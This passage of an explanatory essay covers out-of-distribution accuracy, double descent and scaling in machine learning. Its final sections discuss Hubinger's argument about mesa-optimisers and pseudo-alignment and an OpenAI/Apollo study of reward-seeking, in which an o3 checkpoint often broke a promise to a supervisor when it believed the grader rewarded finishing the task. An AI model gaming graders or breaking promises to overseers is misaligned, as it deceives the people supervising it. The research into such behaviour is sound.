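In the most striking case, models were trained on four collections of chest X-rays, and the shifted images came from a fifth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.85 over all the new images, but $-0.97$ on a selected subset of 40,000 and $-0.83$ on one of 50,000. It was weaker at 55,000 (the paper gives $-0.46$ in one place and $-0.60$ in another) and close to zero at 60,000. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or with conditions of the pleura, the membranes around the lungs.

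MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a university news article, describes how this could happen. A model might learn to associate an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays with a disease, and then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking. It also quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations support the weaker claim that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse on those examples.

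### Could the selection create the reversal?

An obvious objection is that OODSelect chooses examples by their outcomes. Among tens of thousands of images, the better models will get some wrong by chance, and collecting those images would produce a negative correlation even if there were no real one. ImageNet-A was also selected by outcome, since it consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on it departs sharply from the usual linear trend. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 do little better than chance on it, while accuracy rises steeply among the better ones.

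Chance can't fully explain the reversal in the X-rays. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation on others. The reversal persisted, though it was weaker when the two sets of models came from different families of architecture. The smaller test set is not the cause, since random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation. The mix of classes is not the cause either, since images without an abnormality make up 39% of the subset of 55,000 and 38% of all the new images.

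Wrong labels in the new data are harder to rule out. A better model's predictions match wrong labels less often, so mislabelled images would produce a reversal that also appears in held-out models. The researchers checked for this by selecting the images that the most models got wrong, and the correlation on those images was usually near zero or positive. This check only partly settles the question, because an image that nearly every model gets wrong can't distinguish good models from bad ones, whatever the reason for the errors.

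They also tested models that match images to text descriptions and had no explicit training on any of these tasks. For these models, the correlation on the selected X-rays was $+0.94$. If the selected images were simply mislabelled, we would expect the better of these models to do worse on them too. The reversal therefore seems to come from something that models learn from the four training collections. That could be a spurious feature, or it could be a difference in how hospitals define an abnormality, since the collections have different labelling guidelines. A difference in definitions would be a concept shift.

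A correlation also doesn't show how large the differences in accuracy are. Suppose model B is 2 points less accurate than model A on the 77% of X-rays in the reversed subset and 20 points more accurate on the rest. B is then about 3 points better overall. If many models followed this pattern, the correlation on the subset could be close to $-1$ even though the loss there was small. The selected subsets are a good reason to report results for separate groups of patients, but they don't show that choosing the model with the best ID accuracy would be a mistake for the hospital as a whole. In the conference abstract, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation, which fits the evidence better than the preprint's "is often".

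*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods that predict OOD accuracy from unlabelled data, including one based on how much models agree with each other. The comparison used 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions such as blur but generally failed on natural shifts. For now, checking whether a new setting follows the line requires at least some labelled examples from it.

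### Language models on several shifted test sets

Language models are used under many kinds of shift, so it matters whether a model that does well under one also does well under others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied this with OPT and OLMo2, two older families of openly available models with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 128 examples from either the SNLI or the MNLI data set, and tested it on seven other data sets.

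Accuracies on two OOD test sets may correlate only because both rise with ID accuracy during training. To remove this effect, they measured all the accuracies at many points during fine-tuning, predicted each OOD accuracy from the ID accuracy, and subtracted the prediction from the actual value. These differences resemble effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from stages of training instead of from many models. They then correlated the differences on one test set with those on another.

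The correlations followed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not strengthen with model size. This is compatible with accuracy on the line, because if ID accuracy completely determined OOD accuracy, only random differences would remain, and we would expect no consistent correlation between them. But it means that a model that does better than expected on one shifted test set may do worse than expected on another.

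Models with similar test accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on shifted data. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model reached 96.1% on new SNLI examples and the largest OLMo2 model reached 98.0%. On SciTail, which comes from science exam questions, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo2 60.7%. On PAWS, a set of deliberately misleading paraphrases, OPT scored 49.7% and OLMo2 69.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

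Larger models were not more accurate on every dataset. Among OPT models trained on MNLI, in-distribution accuracy rose from 81.6% for the smallest to 89.0% for the largest, and accuracy on SNLI rose from 72.7% to 86.8%, but accuracy on PAWS stayed below 50% at every size. In the OLMo2 family, the middle-sized model had lower in-distribution accuracy than the smallest. These results are averages of only three runs, which in some cases varied widely, and they concern a single task. Boglioni and colleagues also could not establish whether the pretraining data included any of the test sets.

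### Model size in these experiments

If OOD error rises and falls with ID error as a model grows, double descent also appears on the shifted data, with its peak at the same model size. Suppose a network's ID error is 15% at the peak and 10% at its largest width. On Recht and colleagues' linear fit for CIFAR-10, its OOD error would fall from 29% to 21%, and the gap between the two errors would fall from 14 points to just under 11. This would match the theorem on random-feature models under hard shifts.

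But hardly anyone has tested this directly. The studies of 2019 to 2021 mostly compared different architectures, in the versions people would want to use. Belkin and colleagues estimated that many ImageNet networks of the time were too small to interpolate, so much of the ImageNet evidence may come from below the interpolation threshold. Miller and colleagues varied model size and found that it moved models along the line. But they pooled these models with others that differed in regularisation and optimisation, and did not follow one architecture through its peak.

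Label noise makes it riskier to extrapolate from test accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. The clear peak in Nakkiran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNets depended on added wrong labels, but the linear relationship between the two accuracies comes from models trained on the ordinary labels. There is therefore less reason to trust that relationship under the conditions that produce the clearest peak. If the data contain a spurious correlation, the slope may even be negative.

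The experiments of Sanyal and colleagues come closest to a test. They varied the width of their coloured-digit networks from 16 to 2,048 units but trained them all to an exact fit, so every network was past the threshold. Among their satellite networks, the slope was negative for those that fitted the noisy labels and positive for those that did not, but the two groups differed in width, early stopping and regularisation, among other things. Isolating the effect of width would require training a single architecture at many widths on both sides of the threshold, with everything else fixed, and plotting its error on familiar and shifted data against width.

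## Model size and generalisation in today's large models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so each token of its training text is one example. Whether the model is above or below the interpolation threshold depends on how many tokens it learns from and how often it sees them, and both vary a lot between the stages of training.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and repeated text

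Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about 1.04 trillion parameters and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per parameter. Even if a model needed only one parameter per token to fit its training data exactly, Kimi K2 would be far too small. Belkin and colleagues' rule, which multiplies the number of examples by the number of outputs, would put the threshold for an exact fit much higher.

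Counting information leads to the same conclusion. An interpolator has to store whatever part of the labels it can't predict from the inputs. Text can usually continue in several ways, so even a perfect predictor would be uncertain about the next token. If that uncertainty were 2 bits per token, fitting all 15.5 trillion tokens exactly would mean storing 31 trillion bits, or about 30 per parameter. In the usual training format a parameter has only 16 bits, and networks use a fraction of those to memorise data.

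Developers also show a model most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. On a first pass, the loss on each new batch, measured before the model learns from it, estimates in-distribution (ID) loss, because the model has had no chance to memorise that batch.

If pretraining were linear regression with one feature per parameter, the ratio $g$ of features to examples would be 0.07, and label noise would add only about $0.07\sigma^2$ to the error. This far from the peak, making the model larger reduces bias and adds little variance. We should therefore expect steady improvement with size, without a second descent.

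Fine-tuning on a small data set is the opposite case. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models with at least 2.7 billion parameters on at most 128 examples, or over 20 million parameters per example. Every model in such a comparison is far past the threshold, so comparing them can't reveal a peak. A small data set also constrains little of what the model learned in pretraining, so when a larger model does better after fine-tuning, the most likely reason is that pretraining gave it a better starting point.

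Repeated text falls between these cases. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports on language models trained on mostly unique text and a small part repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training tokens, reduced the performance of a model with 800 million parameters to that of a model half its size. For some amounts of repetition, the test loss rose midway through training and then fell again, a double descent over training time. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the damage is worst when the model can memorise the repeated part but needs much of its capacity to do so. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the repeated part would be 100 million tokens before repetition, or one for every eight parameters. A model can thus be well below the threshold for its whole corpus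 but past it for the repeated part.

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Anthropic, 2023) trained much smaller toy models on limited data sets, and its results suggest what may change inside a network during double descent. The models used superposition, which means they represented more things than they had dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. They stored individual training examples this way when data was scarce and general features when there was more, and double descent appeared in the transition. The paper describes the investigation as very preliminary, and toy models are much simpler than language models.

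Data-limited pretraining matters more now because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how best to train when text is limited but computation is not. With 200 million tokens and the usual recipe, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually led to overfitting. When they tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. Similarly, a well-tuned penalty in ridge regression removes the peak in error at the interpolation threshold. Averaging the outputs of independently trained models lowered the loss further, and the best combination of methods matched the baseline's loss with about a fifth of the data.

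| Training | Examples | Parameters | Parameters per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, pretraining | 15.5 trillion tokens | 1.04 trillion | 0.07 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, largest model | 200 million tokens | 1.4 billion | 7 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 11 million | 220 |
| Boglioni and colleagues, smallest model | 128 sentence pairs | 2.7 billion | 21 million |

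### Whether gains from scale are a second descent

They are not evidence of one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss of more than 400 language models with

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens, and $E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. Doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by about a fifth at any size. No term grows with $N$, so the formula has no peak and nothing for a second descent to follow.

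A falling curve alone can't distinguish the first descent from the second. Telling them apart requires either a peak or evidence that the models fit their training data exactly, and pretrained language models provide neither. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* reports that the peak is generally missing from scaling studies of vision transformers too. Early stopping may help explain the missing peak, but for single-pass pretraining the shortage of parameters is enough to explain it.

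This could change if developers keep enlarging models while repeating the same text. But they would have a strong incentive to tune the regularisation, which might prevent the peak.

### Sweeps of model size on unfamiliar data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, tested models of many sizes on text from other sources, such as books and Wikipedia. As model size increased, the loss on these texts fell along with the loss on the training distribution, and the difference between the two stayed roughly constant. In the terms used here, out-of-distribution (OOD) error improved with size and the robustness gap hardly changed. The models were trained on plentiful text, so the results cover only sizes below the interpolation threshold. The shift was also mild, because the other sources were also English prose.

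The most direct evidence from a sweep that crosses the threshold comes from a different task. In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) studied inputs from classes absent from training. A classifier trained on only ten classes can't correctly label an object from an eleventh, but it can give its prediction low confidence. Post-hoc detection computes a score from an already trained classifier, such as its highest class probability, and flags an input as unfamiliar if the score is too low.

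For two known classes, they define a risk with two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[(h(x)-h_0(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[(h(x)-h_0(x))^2\big],$$

where $h(x)$ is the predicted probability of one class. The ideal predictor $h_0$ is close to the best classifier on familiar inputs and close to 1/2 on unfamiliar ones. The risk is therefore low for a model that is confident where it should be and unsure elsewhere. This is neither OOD error nor the robustness gap, because the unfamiliar inputs have no correct label among the known classes.

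Their theory covers least-squares classifiers that use $p$ of the available features, with normally distributed inputs and noisy training targets. It shows that both the ordinary risk and the detection risk peak when $p$ equals the number of examples. The earlier linear example shows why, if we turn a score $z$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an input unrelated to the task, the typical size of the score is the length of the coefficient vector. With 1.1 features per example, this length is about 1.85, so the model's confidence on such an input is about 86%. With ten features per example, the length is 0.36 and the confidence is 59%.

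The larger model's high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs doesn't mean it detects them better. It has learned so little that its uncertainty is nearly as high on familiar inputs, and detection depends on the difference between the two.

The abstract of the first version of *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the peak as infinite. In the later version, outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the risk can't exceed 2, and anything infinite must be in the bounds or the raw scores. This doesn't affect the qualitative result.

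Ben Ammar and colleagues found double descent in out-of-distribution detection for convolutional networks, ResNets and two kinds of vision transformer. The second descent did not always end below the first, so small, underparameterised networks were sometimes the better detectors. The researchers looked to neural collapse for an explanation. This is the tendency of networks late in training to map all examples of a class to nearly the same internal point. They proposed a criterion based on it for choosing between the underparameterised and overparameterised regimes.

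Other recent studies vary either model size or the test distribution, but not both. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 21 detection methods on 56 ImageNet models and eight unfamiliar test sets, but every model is a ResNet-50, so only the training differs. For *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, Zhouluo (2026) trained several architectures on 5,000 to 50,000 CIFAR images, without weight decay or data augmentation. More data helped consistently and more complex models did not, but Zhouluo tested only on familiar data.

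A preliminary experiment in the same study comes close to the missing measurement. Zhouluo fitted polynomials of degree up to 100 to noisy points between 0 and 1, and plotted the curves up to 1.1. At degree 100, the test error was 20.64 with 50 training points and 0.095 with 150. The curve fitted to 50 points swung wildly near 1 and just beyond it. But Zhouluo measured test error only between 0 and 1, and plotted the curves beyond 1 as an illustration.

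For language models, a useful sweep would train one architecture on a fixed, limited text, at sizes below and above the threshold, and measure each model's loss on several other kinds of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trains models of a range of sizes on limited text, and its gains carried over to standard benchmarks. However, it was designed to find the best training recipe, not to measure how performance on unfamiliar data changes around a peak.

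### An argument from AI alignment

In December 2019, shortly after Nakkiran and colleagues published their experiments, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote two posts about what double descent might imply for the behaviour of advanced AI, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* and *Inductive biases stick around*. He asked what sort of solution training selects when many fit the data.

Hubinger's argument starts from the second descent. Past the threshold every model fits the training data, so further gains on test data must come from the inductive bias. If the bias of stochastic gradient descent is roughly a preference for simplicity, then among models with zero training error, larger ones are simpler than smaller ones. The weights contain a lot of noise, and Hubinger was thinking of some "essential complexity" that remains without it, rather than the number of parameters or the literal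 length of the shortest program for the weights.

A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. Hubinger expected a simplicity bias to favour such models because he considered them simple and compressed, since one general search can replace many separate rules. The same bias could also favour pseudo-alignment, in which the learned objective is a simple proxy that agrees with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

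In the second post, Hubinger also argues that past the threshold, all further improvement comes from the implicit prior. This was a reply to some people's expectation that inductive biases would stop mattering as machine learning grew, because in Bayesian statistics enough data overwhelms the prior.

Most of these steps were disputed in the comments. One reader, samsamoa, pointed out that early stopping removes the peak and that practitioners always use something like it. Hubinger accepted this but still thought, more broadly, that bigger models have better inductive biases as well as being able to fit larger data sets. Samsamoa objected to the idea of a sharp change from one regime to the other, arguing that better fit and better inductive bias both improve performance smoothly over the full range of model sizes.

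Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, instead took the implication that larger models are simpler as a reason to doubt that double descent is common in realistic settings, since larger models are more complex. Shah also expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterised, which would make the behaviour of models past the interpolation threshold irrelevant to them. The figures for Kimi K2 support this expectation for pretraining but not for fine-tuning. Shah further distinguished between training a fixed model on more data, which weakens the influence of the inductive bias, and training a larger model on fixed data, which strengthens it. The belief about priors conflates these two cases.

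Matthew Barnett asked whether a person's concept of a dog is simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger answered that the claim applies for a fixed data set, and that people learn from far more data than the classifier does.

Later reviews on the forum were split. One reader valued the idea that bigger models can be simpler. Another complained that the first post did not make clear how much the striking plots depend on label noise. A third, who had come to explain double descent through bias and variance, guessed that the posts' conclusions would no longer hold if the posts were rewritten in those terms.

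### From a smaller norm to the intended behaviour

A second descent doesn't require the larger model to be simpler. In the random-feature model, extra width lowers the error past the interpolation threshold by averaging out the randomness of the features. Averaging the predictions of separate models has the same effect. An average of ten networks is no simpler than one network, but it predicts better for much the same reason that a wider network does.

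In linear models, the theory does show a preference for a small norm. In a comment on *Inductive biases stick around*, John Maxwell objected that people use "simple" to mean both smooth and short to describe, and that neither implies the other. Rounding a model's weights only shortens its description, and penalising their squares only makes it smoother.

The same is true of the earlier example with the input $(1,2)$ and label 5. The shortest fit is $(1,2)$, but $(5,0)$ is the simpler rule to state because it uses only one feature.

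A minimum-norm fit and a shorter rule can behave differently under shift, and the shorter rule is not always more accurate. Suppose a model predicts a room's temperature from 100 thermometers that always agree in the training data. The minimum-norm fit gives each thermometer a weight of 0.01, while a shorter rule uses only the first thermometer, with a weight of 1. If the first thermometer later reads 10 degrees too high, the minimum-norm prediction is off by 0.1 degrees and the shorter rule's prediction is off by 10.

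Wilson on compressibility and *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* on complexity at unseen inputs provide some independent evidence that large trained networks are simpler in Hubinger's sense. This evidence bears directly on the claim about simplicity and doesn't rely on the shape of the test-error curve.

If training does favour short descriptions, whether it produces the intended behaviour depends on which rule is shorter. In the photographs of cows and camels, a rule based on the background may well be shorter than one based on the animal. If the background rule takes 900 bits and the animal rule 1,000, and each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability, the background rule starts out $2^{100}$ times as probable. If every training photograph fits both rules, adding more photographs doesn't change that ratio.

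Each exception makes the background rule longer. If memorising one cow on sand takes 50 bits, the background rule with two exceptions is as long as the animal rule, and with three it is longer. With enough counterexamples, a bias towards shorter rules therefore favours the animal rule, even in a model large enough to memorise them all.

This calculation doesn't depend on parameter counts. The inductive bias matters whenever two rules do equally well on the training data. This can happen on either side of the interpolation threshold, and the experiments on underspecification found models of this kind. Hubinger's conclusion that inductive biases persist is therefore sounder than the argument from double descent he used to reach it. Shah made a similar point about mesa-optimisers, observing that people are "underparameterised" too and should still count as mesa-optimisers.

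The inference to mesa-optimisers in particular remains weak. Maxwell compared it to reasoning that since cats and dogs are both mammals, any given cat is probably a dog. Even if mesa-optimisers are compressible and gradient descent finds compressible functions, the functions it finds may include very few mesa-optimisers.

### When no training example can tell two rules apart

A developer can add images of cows on sand to the training data. The problem is harder when the unintended rule is to do whatever earns a high score. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that aims for high scores, and correctly predicts what the grader will reward, never loses points for doing so. Where the grader rewards the intended behaviour, this model acts exactly like one whose goal is to do what its developers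 intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two kinds of model apart. Their work is relevant here because good performance in training did not show what the model would do when its beliefs about the grader changed. However, they did not study double descent, vary model size or locate an interpolation threshold.

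The researchers took checkpoints, copies saved at different stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two versions of each checkpoint by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one version's documents, the grader prefers some feature $f$ and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other version's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

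$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it} \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the other party prefers it}.$$

The two parties must have opposing preferences because, in earlier tests with a single party, models tended to treat that party's preference as everyone's. A model disposed to please users would therefore also have followed the grader.

The first features were coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over other parties as training went on, while the gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little.

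In the more worrying test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one.

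To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. It also rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in an open model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading.

The honesty result warrants caution. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps by making honesty more prominent, so the fine-tuning changed more than one belief. The researchers also can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the documents that favoured one party. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the strength of the trend in coding style varied between evaluations. Still, the large difference at the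 late checkpoint is hard to explain unless the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.
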